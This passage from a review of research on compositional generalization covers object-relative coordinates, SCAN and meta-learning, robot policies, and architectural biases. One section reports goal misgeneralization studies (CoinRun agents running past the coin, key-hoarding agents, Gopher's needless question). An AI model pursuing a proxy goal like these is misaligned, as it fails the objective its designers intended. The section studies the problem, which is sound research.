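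The 7% figure is based on an interquartile mean, so the failures in Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite, two of the ten games, can have little effect on it. A plain average of the ten games gives a loss of about 18% for the pixel agent and 12% for the transformer with relative coordinates. Pixel agents coped with most of these alterations but failed badly on a few, and on shifted scenes.

### Why the anchor has to be the right object

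Relative coordinates make the input independent of where the scene is on the screen, and they also describe the scene in terms that suit the agent's decision. These two effects are easy to confuse. Derstroff and colleagues separated them in Tag, a game in which the player chases a target among distractors.

Tag takes place in a 10 × 10 arena with two landmarks that never move. The agent steers and accelerates, so the direction the player is facing matters. The coordinates therefore have to be rotated as well as shifted. If the anchor faces in direction θ, and Δx and Δy are an object's distances from it, the new coordinates are

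x′ = Δx cos θ + Δy sin θ
y′ = −Δx sin θ + Δy cos θ.

When the player is the anchor, x′ is how far the object is ahead of the player and y′ is how far it is to the player's left. The table lists both values for two scenes, along with the values when the anchor is a landmark at (2.5, 2.5) that faces right.

| | Scene A | Scene B |
|---|---|---|
| Player | (2, 3), facing up | (6, 5), facing left |
| Target | (2, 6) | (3, 5) |
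| Target relative to the player | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Target relative to the landmark | (−0.5, 3.5) | (0.5, 2.5) |
| Player relative to the landmark | (−0.5, 0.5) | (3.5, 2.5) |

In both scenes, the target is three units straight ahead of the player. Its position relative to the player is therefore the same, and so is the right action if nothing else differs. If positions are measured from the landmark instead, the agent has to learn that two different sets of coordinates require the same action.

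Yet coordinates relative to the landmark protect against a shifted frame just as well, because the landmark moves with the arena and every position relative to it stays the same. If this protection explained why relative coordinates help, measuring from the landmark should work about as well as measuring from the player. The table shows how many times agents caught the target in 500 steps.

| Anchor | Transformer | Fully connected |
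|---|---|---|
| None (absolute coordinates) | 1.8 | 5.6 |
| Player | 22.4 | 21.6 |
| Target | 20.7 | 10.3 |
| Landmark | 1.4 | 5.4 |
| Distractor | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The landmark was no better than absolute coordinates. Because it never moves, subtracting its position c takes away the same amount every time, and the network's first layer can cancel that out by changing its constant term:

W(p − c) + b = Wp + (b − Wc).

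The agent therefore faces almost the same learning problem as before. The target worked well as an anchor for the transformer because the player's position relative to the target also gives the distance and direction between them. A distractor moves randomly, so using it as the anchor adds irrelevant movement to every other object's coordinates.

None of these choices hides the positions of the objects from one another. For any two objects i and j,

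(pᵢ − p_anchor) − (pⱼ − p_anchor) = pᵢ − pⱼ,

so an agent with the landmark as its anchor could in principle work out where the target is relative to the player. Even absolute coordinates contain this information. Within three million training steps, though, the agents didn't learn to use it well. The same gap between having information and learning to use it appeared in Pong, where the ball's position was in the list all along.

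The Tag experiment explains why relative coordinates make a task easier to learn, but it doesn't test how agents with different anchors perform in altered games. The designer also has to choose an anchor that suits the task and is always present. A graph network could avoid that choice by using the displacement between every pair of objects, but it would need 182 directed links for 14 objects instead of a list of 14 positions. Derstroff and colleagues didn't test this.

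## How much of the generalization comes from experience?

An agent that follows the wrong paddle in Pong has the right information in its input, but its training didn't require it to use that information. Varied training can require it, and sometimes that is enough. Ordinary networks, with no built-in objects or relations, have learned to handle new combinations of words, objects and actions almost without error. The variety of the training combinations usually matters more than the number of examples. But one robot policy almost completely failed to learn a task when its training examples were as varied as possible.

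### Lifting objects without practice

Hill and colleagues built their agent from standard parts. A convolutional network processes the image, and an LSTM, a common kind of recurrent network, reads the instruction word by word. A second LSTM gives the agent a memory. The agent has no built-in mechanism for separating one object from another.

The agent moved around a simulated 3D room with a first-person view and 26 possible actions. It learned to find 43 objects by name and to lift 31 of them. In the test, it had to lift one of the other 12, such as a helicopter, with a second object in the room as a distractor. Its accuracy was nearly perfect. In a similar experiment, it practised putting about 20 small objects on a bed or a tray, then placed ten others correctly over 90% of the time.

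These are tests of what Hadley called weak systematicity, because "helicopter" had already followed a verb in "find a helicopter". The physical skill was also easy to transfer because, as Hill and colleagues note, lifting in their simulation hardly depends on an object's shape.

Negation was harder. The agent learned to follow positive instructions, such as "find a box", for every object, but negated instructions, such as "find a not box", for only some of them. The test used negated instructions for the remaining objects. Each room held two objects, so guessing would score 0.50. The last column shows retained performance with 0.50 as the minimum.

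| Words negated in training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Retained performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.40 | −20% |
| 40 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 21% |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 68% |

With six words, the agent did worse than guessing. When told to find something other than a racket, it was more likely to go to the racket. Hill and colleagues suspect that it had learned a separate list of acceptable objects for each negated word, which would not help with a new word. A hundred such lists are presumably harder to learn than one rule. The network was the same in all three cases, so the improvement with more words came from the training.

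### Is a centred view data or built-in structure?

What the agent sees also affects how well it generalizes. Hill and colleagues gave the same network four different views of their bed task, which uses three objects for training and seven for testing.

| View | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gridworld, fixed view of the whole room | 0.40 |
| Gridworld, 5 × 5 squares centred on the agent | 0.60 |
| Gridworld, centred on the agent, whole room visible | 0.64 |
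| 3D room, first-person | 0.63 |

Centring the view accounts for most of the difference between the gridworld and the 3D room. The third row rules out the explanation that a restricted view helps by forcing the agent to remember what it has seen.

A centred view probably helps for the same reason player-relative coordinates did in the Atari experiments. In a fixed view of a 9 × 9 room, an object two squares to the agent's right can appear in 63 places, since the agent can be in any of seven columns and nine rows. In a centred view, it always appears in the same place.

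Hill and colleagues treat the viewpoint as part of the environment. But a view centred on the agent is also an inductive bias, because it makes the learner favour rules based on relative position. An agent with a camera on its body has this bias automatically, while one that watches from the ceiling needs a designer to add it. The result therefore shows only that built-in structure need not be in the network, not that experience can replace it.

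A second comparison isolates experience better. Hill and colleagues trained one network to label still images of two objects in response to instructions such as "find a red ball", and an almost identical network as an agent that walked up to the named object. On new pairings of colour and shape, the classifier scored 0.80 and the agent 1.00. The agent saw each object from many distances and angles, which works like extra variation in the data. The comparison isn't perfect, because the agent also learned from rewards instead of labels and did slightly better in training (1.00 against 0.95).

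Viewpoint may matter less than the variety of objects. In the 3D room, practising with three objects gave 0.63, while practising with about 20 gave over 0.90 in the earlier experiment. (That experiment also included the tray, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.)

### Knowing "jump" but not "jump twice"

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, reported the best-known failures of ordinary networks to generalize systematically. They introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands made from 13 words, each paired with the correct sequence of actions. For example, "jump left" means turn left, then jump. They tried 180 versions of standard recurrent networks, some with attention. The table shows the best average accuracy on four tests.

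| Commands in the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands that need longer action sequences than any in training | 20.8% |
| Commands that combine "turn left" with other words | 90.3% |
| Commands that combine "jump" with other words | 1.2% |

In the last two tests, the training data included the tested verb only by itself, plus every command that used the other verbs. A network that had learned what "twice" means from "walk twice" and "run twice" should have understood "jump twice".

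The difference between "turn left" and "jump" comes from the training data. Commands such as "walk left" include the action of turning left, so that action appeared in many training sequences. The jumping action appeared only as the response to "jump". This affected the networks' internal states. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the state for "run" had a similarity of 0.73 to the state for "look". The closest match for "jump" was "run", at only 0.15, so the network had not grouped "jump" with the other verbs.

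A learner with the right rule could handle combined commands with "jump" without training on any of them. Adding a few to the training set greatly improved accuracy on the rest, which was 38.3% with eight such commands, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32.

High accuracy doesn't prove that a network has learned the rule either. One network that did well with "turn left" could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". Dessì and Baroni found in 2019 that convolutional networks did better on SCAN than recurrent ones, but *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) points out that the convolutional networks' errors were still unsystematic.

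SCAN is also an imperfect test. *Jump to better conclusions* (Bastings et al., 2018) reversed the task, so that networks had to infer the command from the actions. Networks that did well on SCAN did not necessarily do well on the reversed version.

### Practising on 100,000 small languages

Six years later, the same two researchers showed that changing the training could fix the problem with "jump". In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) trained a standard transformer with about 1.4 million weights on 100,000 episodes, each with its own small invented language.

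In one training episode, the made-up word "dax" means a red circle, and "fep" means to repeat the previous word's output three times, so "dax fep" means three red circles. The network receives a few example instructions with their outputs and has to work out the outputs for new instructions. The words mean something else in the next episode, so memorizing their meanings doesn't help. To do well across episodes, the network has to learn how to infer meanings from examples and combine them. Training a network this way is called meta-learning, or learning to learn.

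On a new language, human volunteers gave the correct answer 80.7% of the time. The most systematic of ten trained networks averaged 82.4% when it sampled its responses at random from its predicted probabilities, and got every answer right when it gave its most probable response. The sampled score is close to the human score partly because the training data deliberately included typical human mistakes at about the human rate.

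For SCAN, Lake and Baroni varied the training episodes by swapping the meanings of words of the same type. The table shows the error rates of the same kind of transformer with and without this training.

| Commands in the test | Ordinary training | Meta-learning |
|---|---|---|
| New combinations with "jump" | 99.27% | 0.22% |
| New combinations with "around right" | 51.13% | 0.04% |
| New combinations with "opposite right" | 100% | 0.06% |

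This is strong evidence that a standard network can behave systematically, but the network didn't discover the structure without help. Swapping words of the same type shows it that "jump" and "walk" are interchangeable, which the earlier networks had failed to infer. The designers supplied that knowledge through the data instead of the architecture. They also slightly changed how the transformer processed its examples to handle SCAN's longer sequences.

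The new skill was limited to what the network had practised. The network failed on 100% of the SCAN commands that needed longer action sequences than any in training. Lake and Baroni conclude that meta-learning works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, even if the individual instructions are new. It won't help with a kind of generalization that the training episodes never required.

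### More images or more combinations?

In most of these experiments, adding variety could also mean adding data. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, varied the two separately. They trained networks to recognize two properties of an image, such as its colour and shape. Each property had n possible values, and each value appeared in k combinations during training. They then tested the networks on the remaining combinations.

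When each property had three values and each value appeared in only one combination, a fourfold increase in training images still left accuracy on new combinations 60–80% below accuracy on familiar ones. But this setting almost guarantees failure. If red always comes with squares, a network can identify squares by their color, and training on more red squares won't correct the mistake.

A fairer comparison kept the training set the same size and raised the number of values, leaving out only one combination per value. Accuracy on new combinations improved. It also improved when the number of values stayed the same but training covered more of the combinations. Networks trained on 25–75% of the combinations reached 60–80% accuracy on the rest, and those trained on more than 75% exceeded 90% on most datasets.

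Uselis and colleagues explain the improvement by how the networks represent the two properties. With enough variety, the vector for an image comes close to a sum of one vector for each property:

v(green key) = v(green) + v(key).

If this held exactly, a network could handle a green key after seeing only a red key, a red box and a green box, because

v(green box) + v(red key) − v(red box) = v(green) + v(key).

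Uselis and colleagues prove that if a network represents each combination as an exact sum of one vector per value, and those vectors are sufficiently independent, then two combinations per value are enough to recognize all the others. Real networks needed far more than two because this additive structure appeared only after varied training.

Replacing the convolutional network with a transformer did not improve generalization. Networks pretrained on large image collections did better than networks trained from scratch, but they also improved as later training covered more combinations. Similarly, Kapl and colleagues compared slots and dense encoders and found that the variety of training objects mattered more than the choice of encoder.

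These networks are image classifiers. Uselis and colleagues also chose the best version of each one using the test data, so the results are biased upward. Adding variety can also reduce performance in some cases. In the maze experiments, training on mazes with loops helped networks handle loops but made them less reliable on larger mazes.

### Robots that reach for the wrong object

Robot policies are a harder test because each demonstration is expensive and objects tend to appear in the same places. A vision-language-action (VLA) policy maps camera images and a written instruction to the robot's movements. It usually starts from a network already trained on large collections of images and text, so it has much broader experience than the agents above.

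*Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders, 2026) tested what such policies learn from further training on robot demonstrations. SmolVLA, a policy with 450 million weights, controlled a simulated arm. Five objects lay on a table, and the arm had to grasp the one named in the instruction. Each object appeared in three of five regions during training and in the other two during the test.

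| Measure | Familiar pairings | New pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Grasped the named object | 44% | 0% |
| Grasped any object | 57% | 31% |
| Ended within 5 cm of the named object | 100% | 2% |

The policy could still grasp objects, but it went to the wrong place. Choosing at random among the five objects on the table would bring the arm to the right one about 20% of the time. A rate of 2% suggests that the policy was going to regions where it had found the named object before. A learned association made the results worse than random choice would have, as with negation after six words.

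Training with objects placed everywhere, the obvious remedy, may not be enough. Emukpere and colleagues trained policies at four levels of variation and tested each at the level it was trained on. SmolVLA succeeded 90% of the time when objects stayed within regions of 4 × 6 cm, and between 37% and 48% of the time with larger regions. With objects placed at random across the whole table, it succeeded 2% of the time, even after 100,000 demonstrations. In a comparison at that level, a larger policy, π0.5, succeeded 6% of the time.

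So removing the misleading pattern did not make the policy learn the right rule. The policy also got worse at grasping, and grasped any object in only 12% of attempts. The task was feasible, since the agents that produced the demonstrations succeeded 85–98% of the time. Those agents received exact object positions, but they also learned by reinforcement learning instead of imitation, so the positions may not explain the whole difference.

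### Which new combinations are hardest?

In *Correcting Where, Preserving How*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five pretrained policies on tasks that changed one element at a time. The paper promotes a remedy, so weak results for existing policies help its argument, but the overall pattern agrees with the diagnostic study by Emukpere and colleagues. The table shows success rates in simulation.

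| Policy | Training tasks | New destination | New target object | Object never handled | New scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.6% | 13.5% | 1.5% | 34.5% | 6.5% |
| π0 | 86.0% | 5.0% | 1.5% | 27.0% | 0.5% |
| π0.5 | 94.0% | 40.5% | 25.0% | 49.5% | 41.0% |
| X-VLA | 97.6% | 39.0% | 9.5% | 34.0% | 0.0% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 94.6% | 14.5% | 9.5% | 28.0% | 0.0% |

All five did better with an object they had never handled than when the instruction named a different target in a familiar task. The same was true of a real robot running π0.5, which succeeded in 43 of 50 attempts at its training tasks, 8 of 20 with an unfamiliar object, and 7 of 80 with new pairings of familiar elements. The tasks weren't equally difficult, but the results suggest that learned associations are a bigger obstacle than unfamiliar objects.

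Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the failed policies still had the necessary skills. They moved the simulated arm to a suitable position near the correct object and then let π0.5 take over with its weights unchanged. On eight recombined tasks, its grasp success rate rose from 64.5% to 95.8%.

Their full method keeps checking whether the policy is heading for the right object and corrects it if not. This raised π0.5's average success on the changed tasks from 39.0% to 94.5% with exact object positions, and to 87.5% with positions estimated from images. Simply moving the hand to a fixed height above the named object and destination achieved 68.5%. Like the cube-placing system by Mattes and colleagues, the full method keeps a learned skill and uses a separate mechanism to choose where to apply it.

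### Choosing which combinations to demonstrate

If robots fail because their training covers too few combinations, the practical question is how many they need. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*. Their simulated robot had to put one of four objects into one of four containers and then press one of four buttons, which makes 64 possible tasks. Its policy was a transformer trained from scratch on top of a fixed, pretrained image encoder.

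The smallest training set that includes every object, container and button has four tasks. Each object in such a set appears with only one container and one button, just as red always appeared with squares. A policy trained on such a set succeeded less than 1% of the time on the other tasks.

Sixteen tasks are enough to include every pair of elements. One way to choose them is to number the objects, containers and buttons from 0 to 3 and set

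button = (object + container) mod 4.

This gives one task for each object-container pair, and each object and each container is also paired with every button once. Training on 16 tasks that covered every pair led to 78.2% success on the other 48. Training on all 64 tasks gave 78.6%. When demonstrations were scarce, the 16-task set did better because the robot saw each task more often.

Wang and colleagues relate this to a bound on how much worse a policy's loss can be on the test tasks than on the training tasks. Let p and q be the training and test distributions, l the full instruction, lᵢ one part of it and l₋ᵢ the other parts. Let z be what the robot observes and a its action. If the loss never exceeds M, the difference is at most

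M · (‖q(lᵢ) − p(lᵢ)‖ + E‖q(l₋ᵢ | lᵢ) − p(l₋ᵢ | lᵢ)‖ + E‖q(z, a | l) − p(z, a | l)‖),

where ‖ ‖ adds up the absolute differences between two distributions and E is an average over the training instructions. The first term compares how often each part occurs, and the second compares how the parts combine. The third compares what the robot sees and should do under the same instruction.

The bound explains why covering every part isn't enough, but not why covering every pair works so well. If all 64 tasks are equally common in the test, the second term, which ranges from 0 to 2, is 1.875 for the four-task set and 1.5 for the 16-task set. This reduction is too small to account for the rise in success from under 1% to 78%. The policy must also have learned to ignore parts of the instruction that don't matter at the current step.

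A further experiment supports the idea that narrow training teaches skills but not when to use them. Wang and colleagues took a policy trained on four tasks and gave it one demonstration of each of the 64 tasks. Its success rate on the 60 tasks it hadn't originally been trained on rose from 0.4% to 54.7%. Training from scratch with the same total number of demonstrations worked much worse. The result is no longer zero-shot, but one demonstration per task would hardly be enough to teach the movements.

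*Same Scene, Different Task* (2026) describes two other ways to help VLA policies handle new combinations, neither of which requires a network with built-in object representations. One combines learned behaviours while the robot is in use. The other generates artificial demonstrations of new combinations and keeps the successful ones.

### Does adding object structure to a robot policy help?

*ObjDream* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares versions of one VLA policy with and without object representations. The additions include slots that each store an object's identity separately from its current state. The full version also represents relations between objects and learns to predict how they will move. The table shows success under altered conditions without further training.

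| Policy | All changes | New layout | New lighting | New background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without object slots | 81.2% | 80.0% | 91.7% | 92.4% |
| With object slots | 82.1% | 78.9% | 95.6% | 96.9% |
| With slots, relations and prediction | 84.4% | 81.2% | 98.4% | 98.5% |

Slots helped with lighting and backgrounds but not with new layouts. The results were similar in the altered Atari games, where a list of objects helped agents handle new colours but did not reliably help with changes in position. Even the full version gained only 1.2 points on new layouts, and π0.5, which has no slots, scored higher overall at 85.7%. On a real robot under changed conditions, the full version succeeded 55% of the time and π0.5 53%.

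These gains don't come from architecture alone. The slot encoder added weights to the policy and learned from extra labels, such as object outlines. The tests changed the conditions of familiar tasks but didn't include new combinations of objects and instructions.

Zhang and colleagues tested new combinations on four policies designed to follow instructions more closely or identify the right object more reliably. Three averaged between 3.4% and 24.4%, below the 39.0% of the unmodified π0.5. The fourth, a modified π0.5, reached 41.4% but fell from 94.0% to 81.4% on the original tasks. Only this last comparison used the same underlying policy, so the other three are weak evidence about the effect of the design itself.

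Wang and colleagues provide a better-matched test, though of a different kind of structure. They compared two policies that used the same transformer and demonstrations. One received the whole instruction, and the other received only the part relevant to the current step. When the robot had to place an object and press a button, the second policy generalized better from few training tasks, because irrelevant parts of the instruction couldn't mislead it. However, it also had the advantage of an error-free signal for which step came next.

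The same restriction hurt performance when the steps depended on each other. In another task, the robot had to put two objects into different containers, and the instruction named only the second container. To choose a container for the first object, the robot had to know where the second would go. The restricted policy didn't have that information during the first step, so it kept using the container that the second object needed, even after training on every task. The policy that received the whole instruction made this mistake much less often once its training covered every pairing of the first object with the second container.

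## When two goals fit the training data, does architecture decide which one is learned?

In experiments with text, architecture can decide which of two rules a network learns. A network built around the grammatical structure of sentences learned grammatical rules, while most other networks learned rules about word order. But networks without this architecture also learned grammatical rules after pretraining on ordinary text, and in one image experiment three very different networks all relied on colour. None of these networks was an agent, and it is still an open question whether changing only an agent's architecture changes the goal it pursues.

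### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 points for touching the coin, which also ends the level. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 automatically generated levels for 200 million steps, always with the coin at the right end, next to a wall. An agent could therefore earn the same reward by learning to get the coin or by learning to go to the end of the level.

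When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agents still got past the obstacles but generally ran past the coin. They missed it less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so the coin still had some effect on their behavior.

Langosco and colleagues think inductive biases mostly determine which goal an agent learns. They expect it to learn the easier goal, either because that goal depends on simpler features or because it gives more frequent feedback. Their Keys and Chests game illustrates the effect of feedback. The agent earns a reward only for opening chests, and opening each chest uses up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

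These experiments show a preference but don't identify its cause, because all the agents used the same kind of convolutional network and the same training algorithm. One result suggests that the network's layout isn't the whole explanation. The agent's policy shares its convolutional layers with a critic, which estimates future reward. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, yet the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. Apparently, the policy had learned "go right" and the critic had learned "get to the wall", even though they trained on the same levels and shared most of their network.

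A small number of training levels that separate the two goals can change which one the agent learns. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why the percentage matters. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1, and a fraction α of the training levels separates the intended goal from a substitute. An agent that always pursues the substitute does as well as possible on all the other levels, so its average return is at most α below the best possible. If training accepts any policy within ε of the best, it can accept this one when α ≤ ε. The theorem leaves out inductive bias by design, so it shows only that training could end this way and can't predict which goal the agent will learn.

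Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze, using a network similar to the one in CoinRun. When the cheese was usually in the top left corner, the mouse learned to go to the corner unless about 10% of training levels had the cheese elsewhere. When the cheese was usually on a dish, separating the two in about 1% of levels was enough for the mouse to learn to seek the cheese. So the same kind of network needed roughly ten times as many such levels in the corner task as in the dish task. In the corner task, methods that repeatedly trained on the levels where the mouse fell furthest short of the best possible return needed the cheese to be elsewhere in 1% of levels or fewer.

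### Would knowing the biases make the goal predictable?

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) argues that if inductive biases determine which goal an agent learns, understanding them should help researchers predict that goal. It also suggests that researchers might change the biases to favor the intended goal. The paper proposes this as a direction for research and doesn't offer a method.

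Shah and colleagues give examples from very different systems. In one, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following a partner that knew the order. When they swapped in a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following it and scored far worse than an agent moving at random. The trained agent did this even though its input included the penalties it was receiving.

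Another example is Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Its prompt contained ten sample dialogues in which the model asks for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluates an expression. Asked to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it replied "What's 6?" This behaviour fits the goal of asking at least one question before answering.

In a third example, an agent collects apples and can pick up shields against monsters. After training on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, the agent kept collecting shields even after destroying all the monsters. Training on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, fixed this.

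Convolutional agents are therefore not the only ones that learn unintended goals. But Shah and colleagues didn't compare architectures on the same task, and they designed many of the examples to go wrong, so the examples can't show which networks are more likely to learn an unintended goal.

### Two ways to form a question

Text makes it easier to isolate the effect of architecture, because researchers can train hundreds of networks on identical ambiguous data. In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) used English questions, where two rules can turn "The zebra does chuckle" into "Does the zebra chuckle?" The syntactic rule moves the main verb's auxiliary, here "does", to the front, while the word-order rule moves whichever auxiliary comes first.

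The two rules turn "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle" into different questions. The syntactic rule gives "Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?", and the word-order rule gives "Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?" In training, the networks copied sentences of this kind but never turned them into questions.

When networks first had to turn such a sentence into a question, most garbled everything after the first word. McCoy and colleagues therefore looked only at the first word, which is enough to tell which rule a network followed. They also tested networks on a second task, changing sentences from past to present tense. In "my zebra by the yaks swam", the syntactic rule makes the verb agree with "zebra" and gives "swims", while the word-order rule makes it agree with the nearest noun, "yaks", and gives "swim".

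The table shows how often each network followed the syntactic rule when the two rules disagreed. Each figure is the median of 100 training runs. A GRU is a recurrent network similar to an LSTM.

| Network | Questions | Tense |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, no attention | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| GRU, no attention | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| GRU, attention based on position | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| Simple recurrent network, attention based on content | 0.64 | 0.00 |
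| LSTM variant designed to capture nested structure | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| GRU, sentence structure marked with brackets | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| Tree network, uninformative trees | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Tree network, correct trees | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Architectural details with no obvious connection to grammar had large effects on the question task. An LSTM's memory values can grow without limit, while a GRU's stay between −1 and 1. When both networks used attention based on position, limiting the LSTM's values raised its score from 0.05 to 0.43, and removing the GRU's limit lowered its score from 0.78 to 0.54. McCoy and colleagues suggest that unlimited values make it easier to count words, and so learn a rule about word order. But no network that read its input word by word preferred the syntactic rule on both tasks, so none had a general preference for syntax.

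Only the tree network with correct trees preferred the rule based on grammatical structure. It combines words into phrases and phrases into a sentence, following the sentence's grammatical structure, and it produces its output by the reverse process. The preference disappeared when the trees didn't match the grammar, and adding brackets to the input didn't give the GRU the same preference. Neither tree-shaped computation nor information about the structure was therefore enough by itself; the network's computation had to follow the correct structure. McCoy and colleagues supplied that structure, so the preference came partly from knowledge that the network didn't have to learn.

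The tree network's architecture made it less likely to learn the word-order rule but did not prevent it from doing so. When McCoy and colleagues added examples that separated the two rules, tree networks and ordinary GRUs learned either rule about equally well. On questions, both types reached 100% whichever rule the examples supported.

### The middle symbol or the fifth

Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What They Do When in Doubt*, compared more types of network on a much simpler problem. They trained each network on four nine-letter strings. For example, the answer to *aaaabaaaa* is *b*, and to *bbbbabbbb* it is *a*. A network could fit these strings by learning to output the middle letter, which they call the hierarchical rule, or the fifth letter, which they call the linear rule. The two rules can give different answers on shorter or longer strings. In *aaaaaabaaaaaa*, the middle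 letter is *b* and the fifth is *a*.

They ran each network with 100 random seeds and counted how many runs followed one rule perfectly. Many runs followed neither, so they also measured how easily each network could learn each rule. They revealed a rule's answers in batches and retrained the network after every batch. The description length of the rule is then

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | xₜ),

where p(yₜ | xₜ) is the probability that the network gave to the rule's answer yₜ for the string xₜ before seeing it. A network that is certain of every answer in advance has L = 0, so a lower value means a stronger bias towards the rule.

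| Network | Runs following the middle rule | Runs following the fifth-letter rule | L, middle | L, fifth letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 5% | 0% | 31.0 | 61.8 |
| LSTM with attention | 30% | 0% | 26.3 | 57.2 |
| Transformer | 69% | 0% | 4.8 | 35.0 |
| Convolutional | 0% | 100% | 202.6 | 0.0 |

The convolutional network and the transformer learned opposite rules from the same training data. This is strong evidence that network design can determine which rule is learned, but not that convolution itself was responsible, because the two networks also represented position differently. The convolutional network learned a separate vector for each position, which may have made "fifth" an easy rule to express, while the transformer used a fixed mathematical pattern.

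The middle-letter rule is also doubtful evidence of a preference for hierarchy. A network could give the same answers by choosing the letter that occurs only once or, if all the letters are the same, that letter. This alternative fits all the training and test strings and requires no notion of nesting.

Other tasks ranked the architectures differently, so none of them is generally more likely to learn the more systematic rule. After training on a single example that turned 40 *a*s into 40 *b*s, LSTMs learned to produce as many *b*s as there were *a*s in at least 99% of runs, while transformers and convolutional networks nearly always produced 40 *b*s whatever the input. When the example had only ten letters, no LSTM run learned to match the number perfectly. On a task resembling "jump twice", 75% of convolutional runs applied the equivalent of "thrice" correctly to new words after 36 examples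 of its use, but 82% of transformer runs ignored it.

### A preference learned from ordinary text

McCoy and colleagues concluded that a preference for syntax may require syntactic structure in the network. In *Coloring the Blank Slate*, Mueller, Frank and colleagues (2022) found that pretraining can also produce this preference. They used transformers with no built-in grammar. Other researchers had pretrained these models on large amounts of text by having them fill in or reconstruct damaged passages. Mueller and colleagues then trained them further on ambiguous questions in English and German.

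A second task was to turn active sentences into passive ones. In "the zebra upon the yak confused your orangutans", the syntactic rule moves the object, "your orangutans", to the front, while the word-order rule moves the second noun phrase, "the yak". The second noun phrase was the object in every training example, so both rules fit the training data. The table shows how often each network followed the syntactic rule in the test.

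| Network | English questions | German questions | English passives | German passives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, no pretraining | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| Small transformer, no pretraining | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| mBART, pretrained | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| mT5, pretrained | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| mT5, random weights (highest score reached) | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

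The pretrained networks were much larger than those trained from scratch, but size probably doesn't explain the difference in their results. Mueller and colleagues replaced mT5's pretrained weights with random ones and trained it on the same tasks (last row). Even its best scores were far below those of the pretrained version. It didn't consistently follow the word-order rule either, so size may have weakened the preference for that rule without creating a preference for the competing one.

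Decisive examples, which fit only one of the two rules, were probably rare in mT5's pretraining. Mueller and colleagues searched 118 million sentences from its English training text for statements followed by the matching question, and found 13 pairs, all of which fit both rules. They estimate that mT5's entire English training included about two decisive pairs. However, the same sentence structures had probably appeared in other contexts, so the test sentences were less unfamiliar to mT5 than to the small networks.

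The small transformer's scores also make it harder to generalize from Kharitonov and Chaabouni's results. Both groups trained one-layer transformers from scratch, yet the transformers mostly followed the rule labelled hierarchical for strings of letters and the word-order rule for sentences. "Hierarchical" refers to a different rule in each experiment, and the sentence experiment had 100,000 training examples instead of four. A preference observed on one task may not hold for the architecture in general.

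### Three networks that all chose colour

In images, the choice is often between visible properties, such as colour and shape. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on simple drawings in which colour, shape, size and orientation each predicted the class perfectly. For example, each class might have its own colour and its own shape. The researchers then tested the networks on new combinations in which each property indicated a different class.

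A fully connected network, a residual convolutional network (ResNet) and a vision transformer, each run ten times, all classified the new images almost entirely by colour. The fully connected network and the transformer scored no better than chance when judged by any other property. The ResNet also picked up some information about size, shape and orientation, in that order, so architecture affected how strongly the networks preferred colour but not which property came first. On photographs of faces, all three relied more on ethnicity than on gender, and more on gender than on age.

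Scimeca and colleagues attribute the shared preference to simplicity. They call a property simple if a short program can compute it. They argue that far more settings of a network's weights correspond to simple rules than to complex ones, so training is more likely to find a simple rule, whatever the architecture. When they removed colour as a clue, the networks mostly used size instead.

This may explain why architecture mattered more in the text experiments. If one rule is much easier than the other for every network, they may all learn the easier rule, but if the gap in difficulty is smaller, the architecture could determine which rule is learned. No experiment here varied both the architecture and the gap in difficulty, so this is only a possible explanation.

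In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognize shapes or handwritten digits with added textures, and varied how reliably the texture predicted the correct class early in training. They then tested the networks on images in which the object and the texture indicated different classes.

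| Task and early training | Network | Chose by object | Chose by texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, highly predictive texture | Convolutional | 6% | 88% |
| Shapes, highly predictive texture | Vision transformer | 4% | 94% |
| Digits, texture matched 25% of the time | Convolutional | 63% | 14% |
| Digits, texture matched 25% of the time | Attention | 95% | 2% |
| Digits, texture always matched | Convolutional | 3% | 90% |
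| Digits, texture always matched | Attention | 48% | 40% |

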